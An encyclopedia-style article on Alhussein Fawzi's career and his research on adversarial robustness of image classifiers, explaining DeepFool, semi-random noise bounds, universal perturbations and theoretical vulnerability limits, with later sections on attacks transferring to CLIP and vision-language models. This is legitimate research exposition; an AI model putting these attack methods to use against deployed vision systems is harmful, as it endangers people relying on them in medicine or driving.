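# Alhussein Fawzi: career and research from adversarial robustness to algorithm discovery

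## Career, collaborators and the problem he began with

Alhussein Fawzi is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Hiverge, a company in Cambridge, England. He co-founded it to sell automated algorithm discovery, in which computers search for procedures that solve a problem better than the known ones. As a doctoral student and postdoctoral researcher, he studied why image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, change their answers when a picture is altered too slightly for a person to notice. He then led the work on AlphaTensor and FunSearch, two systems that discover algorithms, at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

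Fawzi is chief executive of Hiverge, according to Dina's *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge* (2026), a news report of 3 December. Descriptions of him as a DeepMind researcher are out of date. Innovators Under 35's *Alhussein Fawzi* (2023), a profile for an award he won that year, lists Google DeepMind as his employer, but a 2025 speaker biography from the RAISE Summit describes his time there in the past tense.

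### From Lausanne to DeepMind

Fawzi received a master's degree in electrical engineering from EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, in 2012 and stayed there for his doctorate. IBM awarded him its PhD fellowship in 2013 and 2015. These details come from the author biographies in *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (2017), a review article he wrote with Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, a fellow doctoral student, and their supervisor, Pascal Frossard. Frossard heads the laboratory where they worked, Signal Processing Laboratory 4 (LTS4).

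He defended his thesis, *Robust image classification: analysis and applications* (2016), on 16 December 2016. It runs to 151 pages and has three parts:

- Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that someone chooses in order to make a classifier change its answer. Fawzi gives an efficient algorithm for estimating how small such a change can be, and derives limits on robustness that hold however the classifier learned and that reveal a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.
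- "Semi-random" noise, which is partly random and partly chosen by an adversary. His bounds depend on how curved the classifier's decision boundary is (the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another), and they show that a classifier can withstand purely random noise and still fail when the noise is only mildly adversarial.
- Geometric deformations and occlusions, where part of the object is hidden. Here he offers ways to measure how much a classifier gains from extra layers or from transformed training images, and to find its weak spots.

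After his doctorate, Fawzi became a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he worked with Stefano Soatto. Their main joint paper on robustness, written with Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, is *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018). It maps the regions into which a neural network divides the space of images. Fawzi and Soatto also worked with Safa Cicek on semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples carry labels. Cicek's publication list includes their paper under the title *SaaS: Speed as a Supervisor for Semi-supervised Learning*.

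He moved to DeepMind in late 2017 or in 2018. The review article, published on 13 November 2017, still lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in Los Angeles, while *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), a theoretical paper he wrote with Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi, gives his affiliation as DeepMind. He joined the science team, the group that developed the protein-structure system AlphaFold. In a transcribed talk, Mindstone's *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*, he dates the idea of algorithm discovery to about May 2018. He recalled thinking that most of the algorithms in daily use were decades old and that each had to serve every case, so he considered having a machine generate new ones to suit a particular kind of problem.

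That question eventually became the focus of his career. That same year he was still publishing on classifiers with former colleagues from Lausanne, as in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2018). AlphaTensor followed in 2022 and FunSearch in 2023, each with a paper in *Nature*. He also worked on the early stages of AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system that writes and improves code. In 2023, aged 34, he received the MIT Innovators Under 35 award for the research behind AlphaTensor.

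### Hiverge

Hiverge came out of stealth on 16 September 2025 with $5 million in seed funding. According to Kahn (2025), *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*, Flying Fish Ventures led the round, and Ahren Innovation Capital, Alpha Intelligence Capital and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean also invested. The company had six employees at the time. An undated Built In London directory entry, *Hiverge*, lists eleven employees and gives 2025 as the founding year.

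Hiverge attracted larger investments a year later. On 14 October 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced planned investments in five startups at an event in London, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) lists Hiverge among them. This may be only weak evidence of the quality of Hiverge's technology, since Butcher (2026) argued in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia* that all the companies on the list fit neatly into Nvidia's own strategy. Dina reported on 3 December 2026 that the venture firm Plural had then led a $40 million round, joined by Nvidia and the earlier investors. Hiverge has now raised about $45 million. It plans to spend the new money on its research and infrastructure teams, its platform, the Hive, and sales.

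Airbus is Hiverge's best-documented customer publicly. Hiverge helped it improve how its observation satellites plan which images to take. Other customers work in high-performance computing, logistics, finance and quantum computing. Fawzi told Dina that the greatest economic value lies in algorithms tailored to one company's specific problems, rather than in better general-purpose algorithms. This argument is close to the idea he dates to 2018.

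### The people he worked with

Moosavi-Dezfooli was Fawzi's most important collaborator on robustness. He came to Lausanne from Tehran Polytechnic, took his master's degree at EPFL in 2014 and began a doctorate in the same laboratory. He wrote the paper on DeepFool, a method for finding very small adversarial perturbations, with Fawzi and Frossard. He was also first author of the paper on universal perturbations, single changes that fool a classifier on most images, and he and Fawzi contributed equally to the study with Soatto. His thesis under Frossard, Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), covers topics including robustness and universal perturbations. According to his Imperial College London staff page, *Dr Seyed Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli*, he then spent two years at ETH Zurich and became a lecturer at Imperial.

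Omar Fawzi, of the École normale supérieure in Lyon, worked on the mathematical side. He wrote an early analysis of the limits on robustness with Alhussein and Frossard, co-wrote the paper on universal perturbations, and proved the 2018 theorem about arbitrary classifiers with two co-authors.

Hamza Fawzi, the theorem's third author, is Alhussein's brother and a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge who specialises in optimisation. He also co-founded Hiverge and has kept his Cambridge chair, but sources disagree about his job at the company. Kahn called him a technical advisor, while the company's launch announcement, published a day later by insideHPC as *Google DeepMind Alumni Launch ‘Algorithm Factory’ with $5M Seed Funding* (2025), listed him as chief science officer.

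Bernardino Romera-Paredes, Hiverge's other founder and its chief technology officer, led the work on AlphaTensor and FunSearch with Alhussein. He had also been on the AlphaFold team. Kahn first credits both men with AlphaFold, but later in the article credits only Romera-Paredes. The later version agrees with Alhussein's account in the Mindstone talk that he belonged to the team that produced AlphaFold but was working on algorithms.

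### What he has said about the safety of AI

Fawzi's public remarks concern reliability, meaning whether a system still works when its input differs from what its builders expected. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues wrote that low robustness seriously challenges the use of neural networks where much depends on the answer. Their examples were medical imaging and self-driving vehicles, which must recognise pedestrians and traffic signs despite clutter or deliberate attacks. They also asked for formal certificates of robustness, because nobody can test a network against every possible attack. In the 2018 paper, Fawzi and colleagues noted that a system whose inner workings are hidden is much easier to attack if one perturbation fools several classifiers.

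He returned to the theme in the talk to Mindstone, some weeks after Hiverge's launch. He said conventional solvers for planning problems are safe and easy to deploy but cannot handle millions of variables. He called neural networks "a black box" and "not safe to deploy". The Hive is supposed to avoid both problems by producing ordinary program code, which engineers can read. This was a sales talk, however, and engineers can read code without knowing whether it is correct, especially when it is as long as the 1,600-line planning program he showed the audience. In the launch announcement he also said that Hiverge was creating "algorithmic superintelligence", by which he seems to have meant algorithms beyond the reach of current approaches. None of these remarks concerns alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend) or AI governance, so they are no basis for attributing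 a view on either to him.

### Classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers for each pixel, 150,528 in all, so it corresponds to a point x in a space with that many dimensions. A classifier f assigns a label to every point in the space, including those that look like static. These labels divide the space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet.

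Engineers usually judge a classifier by its risk, the probability that it mislabels an image drawn from the same source as its training data. They estimate the risk by counting errors on images the classifier has not seen. Robustness is a separate property, which concerns how the classifier responds to changes in an image. A perturbation r, which lists a change for each number in an image x, fools the classifier f if f(x + r) differs from f(x). In the strict sense, the adversarial perturbation is the smallest r that does this, and its size is the distance from x to the decision boundary. The review shows a picture that a network labels "whale" and a nearly identical one that it labels "turtle".

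"Smallest" depends on how one measures size, and two measures recur in Fawzi's field:

- The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²), where d is the number of entries.
- The maximum norm is the largest single change: ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|.

The Euclidean norm and the maximum norm can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Suppose a colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Raising every number by 1 is invisible and has a maximum norm of 1, but its Euclidean norm is √150,528, or about 388. Changing a single number by 200 leaves a coloured dot and has a norm of 200 on either measure. The dot is therefore the smaller change by the Euclidean norm, even though it is 200 times larger by the maximum norm.

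A classifier can be perfectly accurate and still have almost no robustness. Fawzi and colleagues show this with a toy example in which the task is to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. Every image with a vertical stripe is also brighter by an imperceptible amount *a*, and every image with a horizontal stripe is darker by the same amount. A simple linear classifier can ignore the stripes, add up the brightness and never make a mistake. But darkening a vertical-stripe image by slightly more than *a* per pixel will flip its answer. Fooling a classifier that had learned the stripe's direction would require repainting the stripe. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that deep networks also rely on features that happen to separate the classes in the data but that people would never use. The toy example shows that this is possible, and the claim that it happens in networks trained on photographs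 is inferred from how easily small perturbations fool them.

The evidence for that ease was new when Fawzi was a doctoral student. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that networks with impressive accuracy on hard image benchmarks changed their answers after tiny additive changes to the image. (One of those colleagues, Joan Bruna, later sat on Fawzi's thesis jury.) They chose a wrong label in advance, then looked for a perturbation r that minimised the size of r, multiplied by a weight c, plus the network's error with respect to the wrong label. A large c favours small perturbations, so they searched for the largest c at which the result still fooled the network.

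The estimates were very accurate, but the repeated searches took a lot of computation on large images, and each search targeted one chosen label even though the nearest boundary might belong to another class. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed a much faster method in 2015. It takes one step in a direction computed from the network's gradient, the rate at which its error changes with each pixel, but gives only a coarse estimate of the smallest perturbation. Researchers also had no settled explanation of why the distances to the boundary were so short.

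## Measuring how easily a classifier can be fooled

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard set out to measure robustness quickly and accurately. They used the distance from an image to the decision boundary. To compare networks, they divided this distance by the Euclidean norm of the image and averaged the result over many images. An average of 0.01 means a change with one-hundredth the norm of the image is typically enough to alter its predicted class.

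How far away the boundary is depends on the direction of travel, and Fawzi's work covers three cases:

- A worst-case perturbation, the adversarial perturbation in the strict sense, takes the shortest route from one particular image to the boundary.
- A random perturbation follows a direction drawn by chance, and its robustness measure is how far one can go before the label changes.
- A universal perturbation is the same for every image. Its measure is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class it changes.

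### DeepFool and the worst case

Moosavi-Dezfooli was first author of *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which studied the worst case. The paper began with a classifier simple enough for the worst case to be calculated exactly. It has two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other, so the boundary between them is the flat surface where f(x) = 0.

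Adding r to the image changes the score by w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). For a given length of r, the product w·r is largest in size when r is parallel to w, and it then equals ‖w‖ times ‖r‖. The shortest r therefore runs along w:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖ is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is 20/5 = 4. The perturbation is −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which moves x to (0.6, 0.8). The score there is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0, so the new point is on the boundary.

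A neural network's score is not linear, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly until the label changes. At each step, it replaces the score with a linear approximation at the current point, using the gradient in place of w, and moves to where that approximation equals zero. This procedure is a form of Newton's method for solving equations.

Suppose DeepFool is applied to a classifier whose boundary is a circle of radius 1, given by f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 = 0. It starts at (3, 0), which is 2 units from the boundary. The score there is 8 and the gradient is (6, 0), so the first step has length 8/6 and ends near (1.67, 0). The next two steps end near (1.13, 0) and (1.01, 0). The points approach the circle without crossing it, which is why DeepFool finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%.

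With many classes, the network computes one score per class and picks the highest. DeepFool computes the gap between the original class's score and each other class's score. Dividing each gap by the length of its gradient gives an estimated distance to the boundary where the two scores are equal, and DeepFool steps towards the nearest boundary. This may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class, because a lower-scoring class can have a nearer boundary if its gap shrinks faster as the input changes.

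Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with Szegedy's repeated search and Goodfellow's one-step gradient method. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Each entry below gives the average size of the perturbation relative to the image, then the time needed to compute one.

| Network and images | DeepFool | Szegedy's search | One-step method |
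|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20; 0.11 s | 0.25; over 4 s | 1.0; 0.02 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11; 0.05 s | 0.12; over 2 s | 0.39; 0.01 s |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023; 1.1 s | 0.024; over 50 s | 0.12; 0.18 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030; 0.22 s | 0.039; over 7 s | 0.13; 0.05 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027; 0.51 s | no figure | 0.035; 0.05 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019; 0.80 s | no figure | 0.047; 0.08 s |

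DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than Szegedy's search and was more than 30 times faster. Its perturbations were also smaller than the one-step method's, partly because that method used one step size for all images. The step was large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of them, so it changed many images more than necessary. When the team measured size by the maximum norm instead, the gap on the four smaller networks narrowed to a factor of two to three.

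The ImageNet results attracted the most attention. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image was enough to fool networks trained on ImageNet, while Fawzi and colleagues put the ratio at 100 in their 2017 review. The measured ratios were about 370 for CaffeNet and 530 for GoogLeNet.

A poor measure of robustness can mislead people about whether a defence works. The DeepFool team retrained one network on images perturbed by the one-step method and tracked its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The one-step method overstated the benefit and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

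DeepFool has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it is not guaranteed to find the shortest route. A perturbation that fools the classifier shows only that the boundary is no farther away than the perturbation's length. The shortest perturbation must end exactly on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found that DeepFool's perturbations often did neither, and that many still worked after being shrunk by several per cent. Adding a step that corrects the direction reduced the median perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.15 to 0.10, so by that standard DeepFool had overstated the network's robustness by half. The corrected method needed 32 gradient computations instead of 14.

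Newer tools have not removed the problem. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, and none scored perfectly for optimality. Published robustness figures are therefore best read as upper limits on the true distance.

### Random noise, and noise that is only partly random

Ordinary noise is much less likely to fool a classifier than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard quantified the difference in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). Fawzi is listed first, but the paper credits him and Moosavi-Dezfooli equally.

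They studied perturbations ranging from random to worst-case. An adversary is limited to a random subspace of dimension m, meaning all the combinations of m random directions, and picks the smallest perturbation within it that changes the label. With m = 1, the adversary can only choose how far to go, in either direction, along a single random line. With m equal to d, the number of entries in the image, the adversary can choose any perturbation, as in DeepFool. The cases in between are the semi-random noise of Fawzi's thesis.

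For a linear classifier, only movement along w changes the score. Think of w as an arrow of length 1 in d dimensions. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and a random subspace of dimension m captures about m/d of the squared length. The part of w that the adversary can use thus has length of about √(m/d), and the perturbation must be longer by the inverse factor:

semi-random distance ≈ √(d/m) × worst-case distance.

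For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (d = 150,528), the factor is about 388 when m = 1 and √1,505.28, or about 39, when m = 100. If the adversary controls a random 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10. A change ten times as large as an invisible one may still be invisible, even though the noise is 99% random.

These factors leave out constants, which matter a lot when m is small. For a flat boundary between two classes, the paper's formulas give a range that holds with 90% probability. At m = 100, it runs from about 33 to 48 times the worst-case distance, but at m = 1 it runs from about 120 to 12,800 times, because a single random line can be almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away.

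The rule also needs the boundary to be nearly flat. To measure curvature, Fawzi and colleagues considered the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. A sharp bend leaves room only for a small ball. Their curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary between two classes, so it is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. Their theorem guarantees the √(d/m) scaling, with somewhat looser constants, if

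κ × (worst-case distance) ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d),

where ζ is close to 1 for large m but grows to about 1,100 at m = 1.

This is a demanding condition. In the example with m = 100, every ball must have a radius at least 11,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary, and for m = 1 the figure is about 800 million. The scaling may well hold under weaker conditions, since the team proved only that these are sufficient. They did not calculate κ for real networks because it is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked almost flat except where the boundaries of several classes met.

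In a more convincing, direct test on 1,000 images for each of four networks, they divided the measured semi-random distance by the predicted one. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for every subspace from d/4 down to d/100 dimensions. For a large photograph, though, d/100 is about 1,500, so neither m = 100 nor m = 1 falls within the tested range. Franceschi (2018, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*) later extended the √d result to other kinds of random noise and found that the predictions matched experiments on deep networks.

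Real adversaries can choose a subspace rather than use a random one. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and a combination of these, invisible in the picture, made a network label it "pineapple". *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports experiments on random subspaces and adds that an adversary would probably have more success with carefully chosen ones.

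### One perturbation for most images

DeepFool requires a new calculation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single change could fool a classifier on nearly all images. The paper again credits its first two authors equally.

They looked for a perturbation that stayed under a fixed size and changed the label of most images in a sample of 10,000 from ImageNet's training set. They then added it, unaltered, to 50,000 images they had not used in the search. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is barely visible. The table gives the perturbation's fooling rate on the network they made it for, and the range of rates across the five other networks.

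| Network used to make the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

Perturbations transferred best between similar networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, but even the weakest pair had a fooling rate of 39%. That rate includes every changed label, even if the original label was wrong. In the DeepFool tests, GoogLeNet mislabelled about 31% of ImageNet pictures without any perturbation.

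A perturbation made from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Most perturbed images received one of a few "dominant" labels. Fawzi and colleagues later found that networks gave these same labels to random points, so the dominant classes seem to fill much of the space of possible images.

Retraining helped only a little. After VGG-F was trained on images with universal perturbations added, a new perturbation fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. After a second round of training the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve it.

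### Why one direction works so often

At a Euclidean norm of 2,000 (about 4% of a typical image's norm), the universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random noise fooled it on 10%. The √d rule predicts that random noise needs a norm of about 20,000, ten times as large, to fool the network. This gap suggests that the boundary faces related directions near different images, because otherwise the best universal perturbation would do no better than random noise.

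Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern in the worst-case perturbations. Each is perpendicular to the boundary and so shows the boundary's orientation near the corresponding image. The perturbations for different images lay mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A random vector drawn from the 100 most important directions fooled 38% of new images. This was well above 10% but well below 85%, so the shared orientation of the boundary explained only part of the effect.

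In a theoretical paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), the same four researchers and Soatto argued that the missing part of the explanation was curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and Fawzi were again equal first authors. Suppose the boundary bends round towards an image, like the inside of a bowl. A sideways move from the image will then reach the boundary sooner than if it were flat. If the boundary bends this way in the same directions near most images, one fixed sideways move will cross it for most of them. The researchers proved that small universal perturbations exist whenever there are enough of these shared directions, and that the perturbations get smaller as the curvature increases.

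To test this, the team estimated the shared curved directions of a small CIFAR-10 network from 100 training images. Random perturbations drawn from those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original search, which had needed at least 2,000 images. The curved directions of different networks also partly overlapped, which would explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Because the same directions can produce many different perturbations, a network that learns to resist some of them can still be fooled by others.

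This is still compatible with the work on random noise, which depends on flat boundaries, if the boundary is almost flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few. A random direction will almost never line up with the curved ones. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) supports this explanation with separate measurements, which also show that images largely share their positively curved directions.

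*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that how easily a classifier can be fooled on a single image depends on the image's distance to the decision boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Curvature alone does not make a classifier easy to fool, because a flat boundary can be very close to the image and a curved one far away. Researchers have observed a link between curvature and vulnerability in neural networks, but it does not hold for classifiers in general.

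In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (November 2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues derived a new formula for boundary curvature and checked it on simple shapes whose curvature they knew. They concluded that earlier estimates, including those by Fawzi's group, contained errors, so the old curvature values are out of date. But they confirmed the main trend, that networks with more curved boundaries tended to be more vulnerable. They also found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, flattens the boundary, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had argued in 2018.

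Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary in up to 50 directions, all at right angles to one another. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, so weak points are not rare, isolated spots. In ordinarily trained networks, the boundary near an image bends away from it on average, although it bends towards it in some directions. This complicates the 2017 explanation, which needs the boundary to bend towards the image in only a few directions, but requires those directions to be common to most images. Paiton and colleagues analysed each image separately, so their results don't show whether images share these directions.

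### Universal perturbations since 2016

The 2016 fooling rates were measured on convolutional networks, which detect local patterns by sliding small filters across an image. Researchers have since found stronger perturbations for such networks. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that perturbations made on AlexNet, an old network, fooled five networks at an average rate of 42.8% with the original method and 64.3% with the paper's new method.

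Many current systems use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Perturbations designed for convolutional networks do not transfer well to transformers. The method in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) gave strong results with perturbations made on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and weaker results with those made on DeiT3, a transformer. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several other studies that found similar limits.

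Transformers are still vulnerable to perturbations designed for them. The clearest evidence concerns CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions and often supply the visual part of larger models that answer questions about images. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found single perturbations that misled many CLIP models, including some not used to create them. The same perturbation worked on different image datasets and also disrupted captioning and question answering in larger vision-language models. It changed pixel values by at most 12 on the 0-to-255 scale, close to the limit of 10 used in 2016. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) extended the idea to text by pairing a fixed image perturbation with fixed wording changes, and reported that the attack transferred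 across models and tasks.

Medical models show the same contrast between random and universal perturbations that Fawzi's group described. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), one perturbation degraded the performance of several independently trained transformers that analyse tissue images, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

Universal perturbations still affect current kinds of vision and multimodal models, though attackers have to make them for the newer architectures. It is less clear how much they matter outside the laboratory, because these experiments mostly add a digital pattern directly to the image file, whereas an attacker in the street has to work through a camera. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (April 2026) noted that nobody had yet evaluated universal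 attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models.

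## Whether every classifier must be vulnerable

DeepFool and similar attacks show that particular networks are easy to fool. Better training might fix this, or some tasks might have no robust classifier. Fawzi studied this question twice, first for simple families of classifiers and then for every possible classifier.

### Limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Frossard studied tasks with two classes. They asked how far from the decision boundary an input can be on average. For linear classifiers, this depends on how far apart the averages of the two classes are. If the classes are equally common and their averages are m₁ and m₂, every linear classifier satisfies

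average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖ + 4MR,

where R is the classifier's risk and M is the largest norm an input can have. The formula contains nothing about training. When the two averages are close together, every accurate linear classifier is fragile.

The paper's running example is the stripe task described earlier, in which a hidden shift brightens each pixel by *a* in one class and darkens it by *a* in the other. With d pixels, the class averages differ by 2a at each pixel, so ‖m₁ − m₂‖ is 2a√d and an error-free linear classifier has an average distance of at most a√d. The classifier that adds up the brightness reaches this limit, so no error-free linear classifier is more robust. With four pixels and a = 0.05, the distance is 0.1, while the images have a norm of about 1.4.

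A quadratic classifier can be much more robust. If the pixels are numbered 1 and 2 down the left column and 3 and 4 down the right, one such classifier is f(x) = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). It equals 1 for a vertical stripe and −1 for a horizontal one, and the extra brightness cancels out. To change the answer, a perturbation has to make two diagonally opposite pixels equal, which takes a change of ½ in each. The distance is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71, seven times that of the linear classifier.

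Fawzi and his co-authors concluded that classifiers are vulnerable when they are too inflexible for their task. They also proposed robustness as a measure of how strong a concept a classifier has learned. Their experiments only partly supported the first idea. On handwritten 4s and 5s, scaled to norm 1, the smallest change that altered the label averaged 0.08 for a linear classifier, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.32 for the most flexible one. On photographs of aeroplanes and cars, flexibility hardly mattered. The averages were 0.04 for the linear classifier, 0.03 for the quadratic one and 0.06 for the best, although the nearest image of the other class was 0.39 away on average.

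The limit for quadratic classifiers can't explain that result. It depends on how much the classes differ in their average products of pairs of pixels, and for the photographs it was 0.87. An accurate classifier must change its answer somewhere between an image and the nearest image of the other class, which already gave a tighter limit of 0.39. The 2015 theory explained why linear classifiers are fragile but did not settle the question for deep networks.

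### A limit for any classifier

In 2018 Fawzi and colleagues dropped all conditions on the classifier and put them on the data instead. They made two assumptions:

- **A generator produces the images.** It takes a latent vector z, a list of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and turns it into an image g(z). Many image-generating networks work this way.
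- **The generator is smooth.** Nearby latent vectors give nearby images, so that ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖) for some increasing, invertible function ω. In the simplest case ω(t) = Lt, and the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L.

The proof then uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, an example of concentration of measure. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If a set of latent vectors has probability Φ(a), then adding every point within distance t of the set raises its probability to at least Φ(a + t). A probability of one half therefore rises to at least 84% when t = 1 and 97.7% when t = 2, whatever the set's shape and however large d is.

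The set that grows most slowly has a flat edge. One example is the set of all vectors whose first number is negative. A vector's distance from that edge is the size of its first number, which averages 0.8, while its length is about √d, where d is the number of dimensions. When d is large, nearly every vector is therefore close to the edge relative to its length.

To apply this to a classifier, take a class i and all the latent vectors that the classifier puts in other classes. Enlarge that set by a distance of ω⁻¹(η). The enlargement takes in vectors of class i from which a short step leads to another class, and smoothness ensures that this step changes the image by at most η. Adding up the classes gives the theorem:

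P(r_in(x) ≤ η) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(aᵢ)].

Here Φ(aᵢ) is the share of inputs that the classifier puts outside class i. The in-distribution robustness r_in(x) is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer and yields an image the generator could produce. Without the generator restriction, the smallest change is no larger, so the limit also applies to ordinary adversarial perturbations.

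With two equally likely classes, both aᵢ are zero and the right-hand side becomes 2Φ(η/L) − 1. At least 68% of inputs therefore lie within L of a change of class, and at least 95% lie within 2L. These percentages rise with more classes, and with ten equally likely classes at least 89% of inputs lie within L.

Whether 2L is small depends on the size of the images. Suppose we scale them so that their average norm equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. If L = 1, a perturbation of 2L is 20% of a typical image at d = 100, 2% at d = 10,000 and 0.2% at d = 1,000,000. The perturbation is tiny only if L stays far below √d.

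Classifiers are most robust when their boundaries are flat in the latent space. To show how much less robust others can be, Fawzi and colleagues considered a classifier that divides the latent space like a checkerboard with cells of side 1. At d = 100, at least 63% of latent vectors are within 0.01 of a change of class, compared with 0.8% for two classes with a flat boundary between them. A boundary that is flat in the latent space can be strongly curved in the space of images, so this flatness differs from the kind Fawzi's group had measured in networks.

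The paper also shows how to turn any classifier into one whose ordinary robustness is at least half its in-distribution robustness. The new classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then applies the original classifier. If a generated image is perturbed by a distance s, the replacement is at most 2s from the unperturbed image, which gives the factor of one half. On generated images, the new classifier gives the same answers as the original.

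### Transfer between classifiers, and the measured gap

The same argument helps explain why one perturbation can fool several networks. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of inputs, and no class takes up more than ½ − δ of them. Then, for a generator with stretch L, the share of inputs for which some single perturbation of size η or less changes both answers is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2) − 2δ.

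Two classifiers that each misclassify 2% of inputs disagree on at most 4%, so at η = 2L the share is at least 75%. This shows that a shared perturbation exists, but the smallest perturbation that fools one classifier may still fail on the other.

To calculate the main limit, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 latent dimensions on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on CIFAR-10. Each robustness figure below is relative to the average norm of an image. The limit is a perturbation size at which, according to the theory, a classifier can be fooled on at least a quarter of images. The other two columns give the size at which classifiers were fooled on a quarter of images in practice.

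| Classifier | Error rate | Theoretical limit | In-distribution robustness | Ordinary robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, SVHN | 11% | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 4.8% | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101, SVHN | 4.2% | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 16.0% | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

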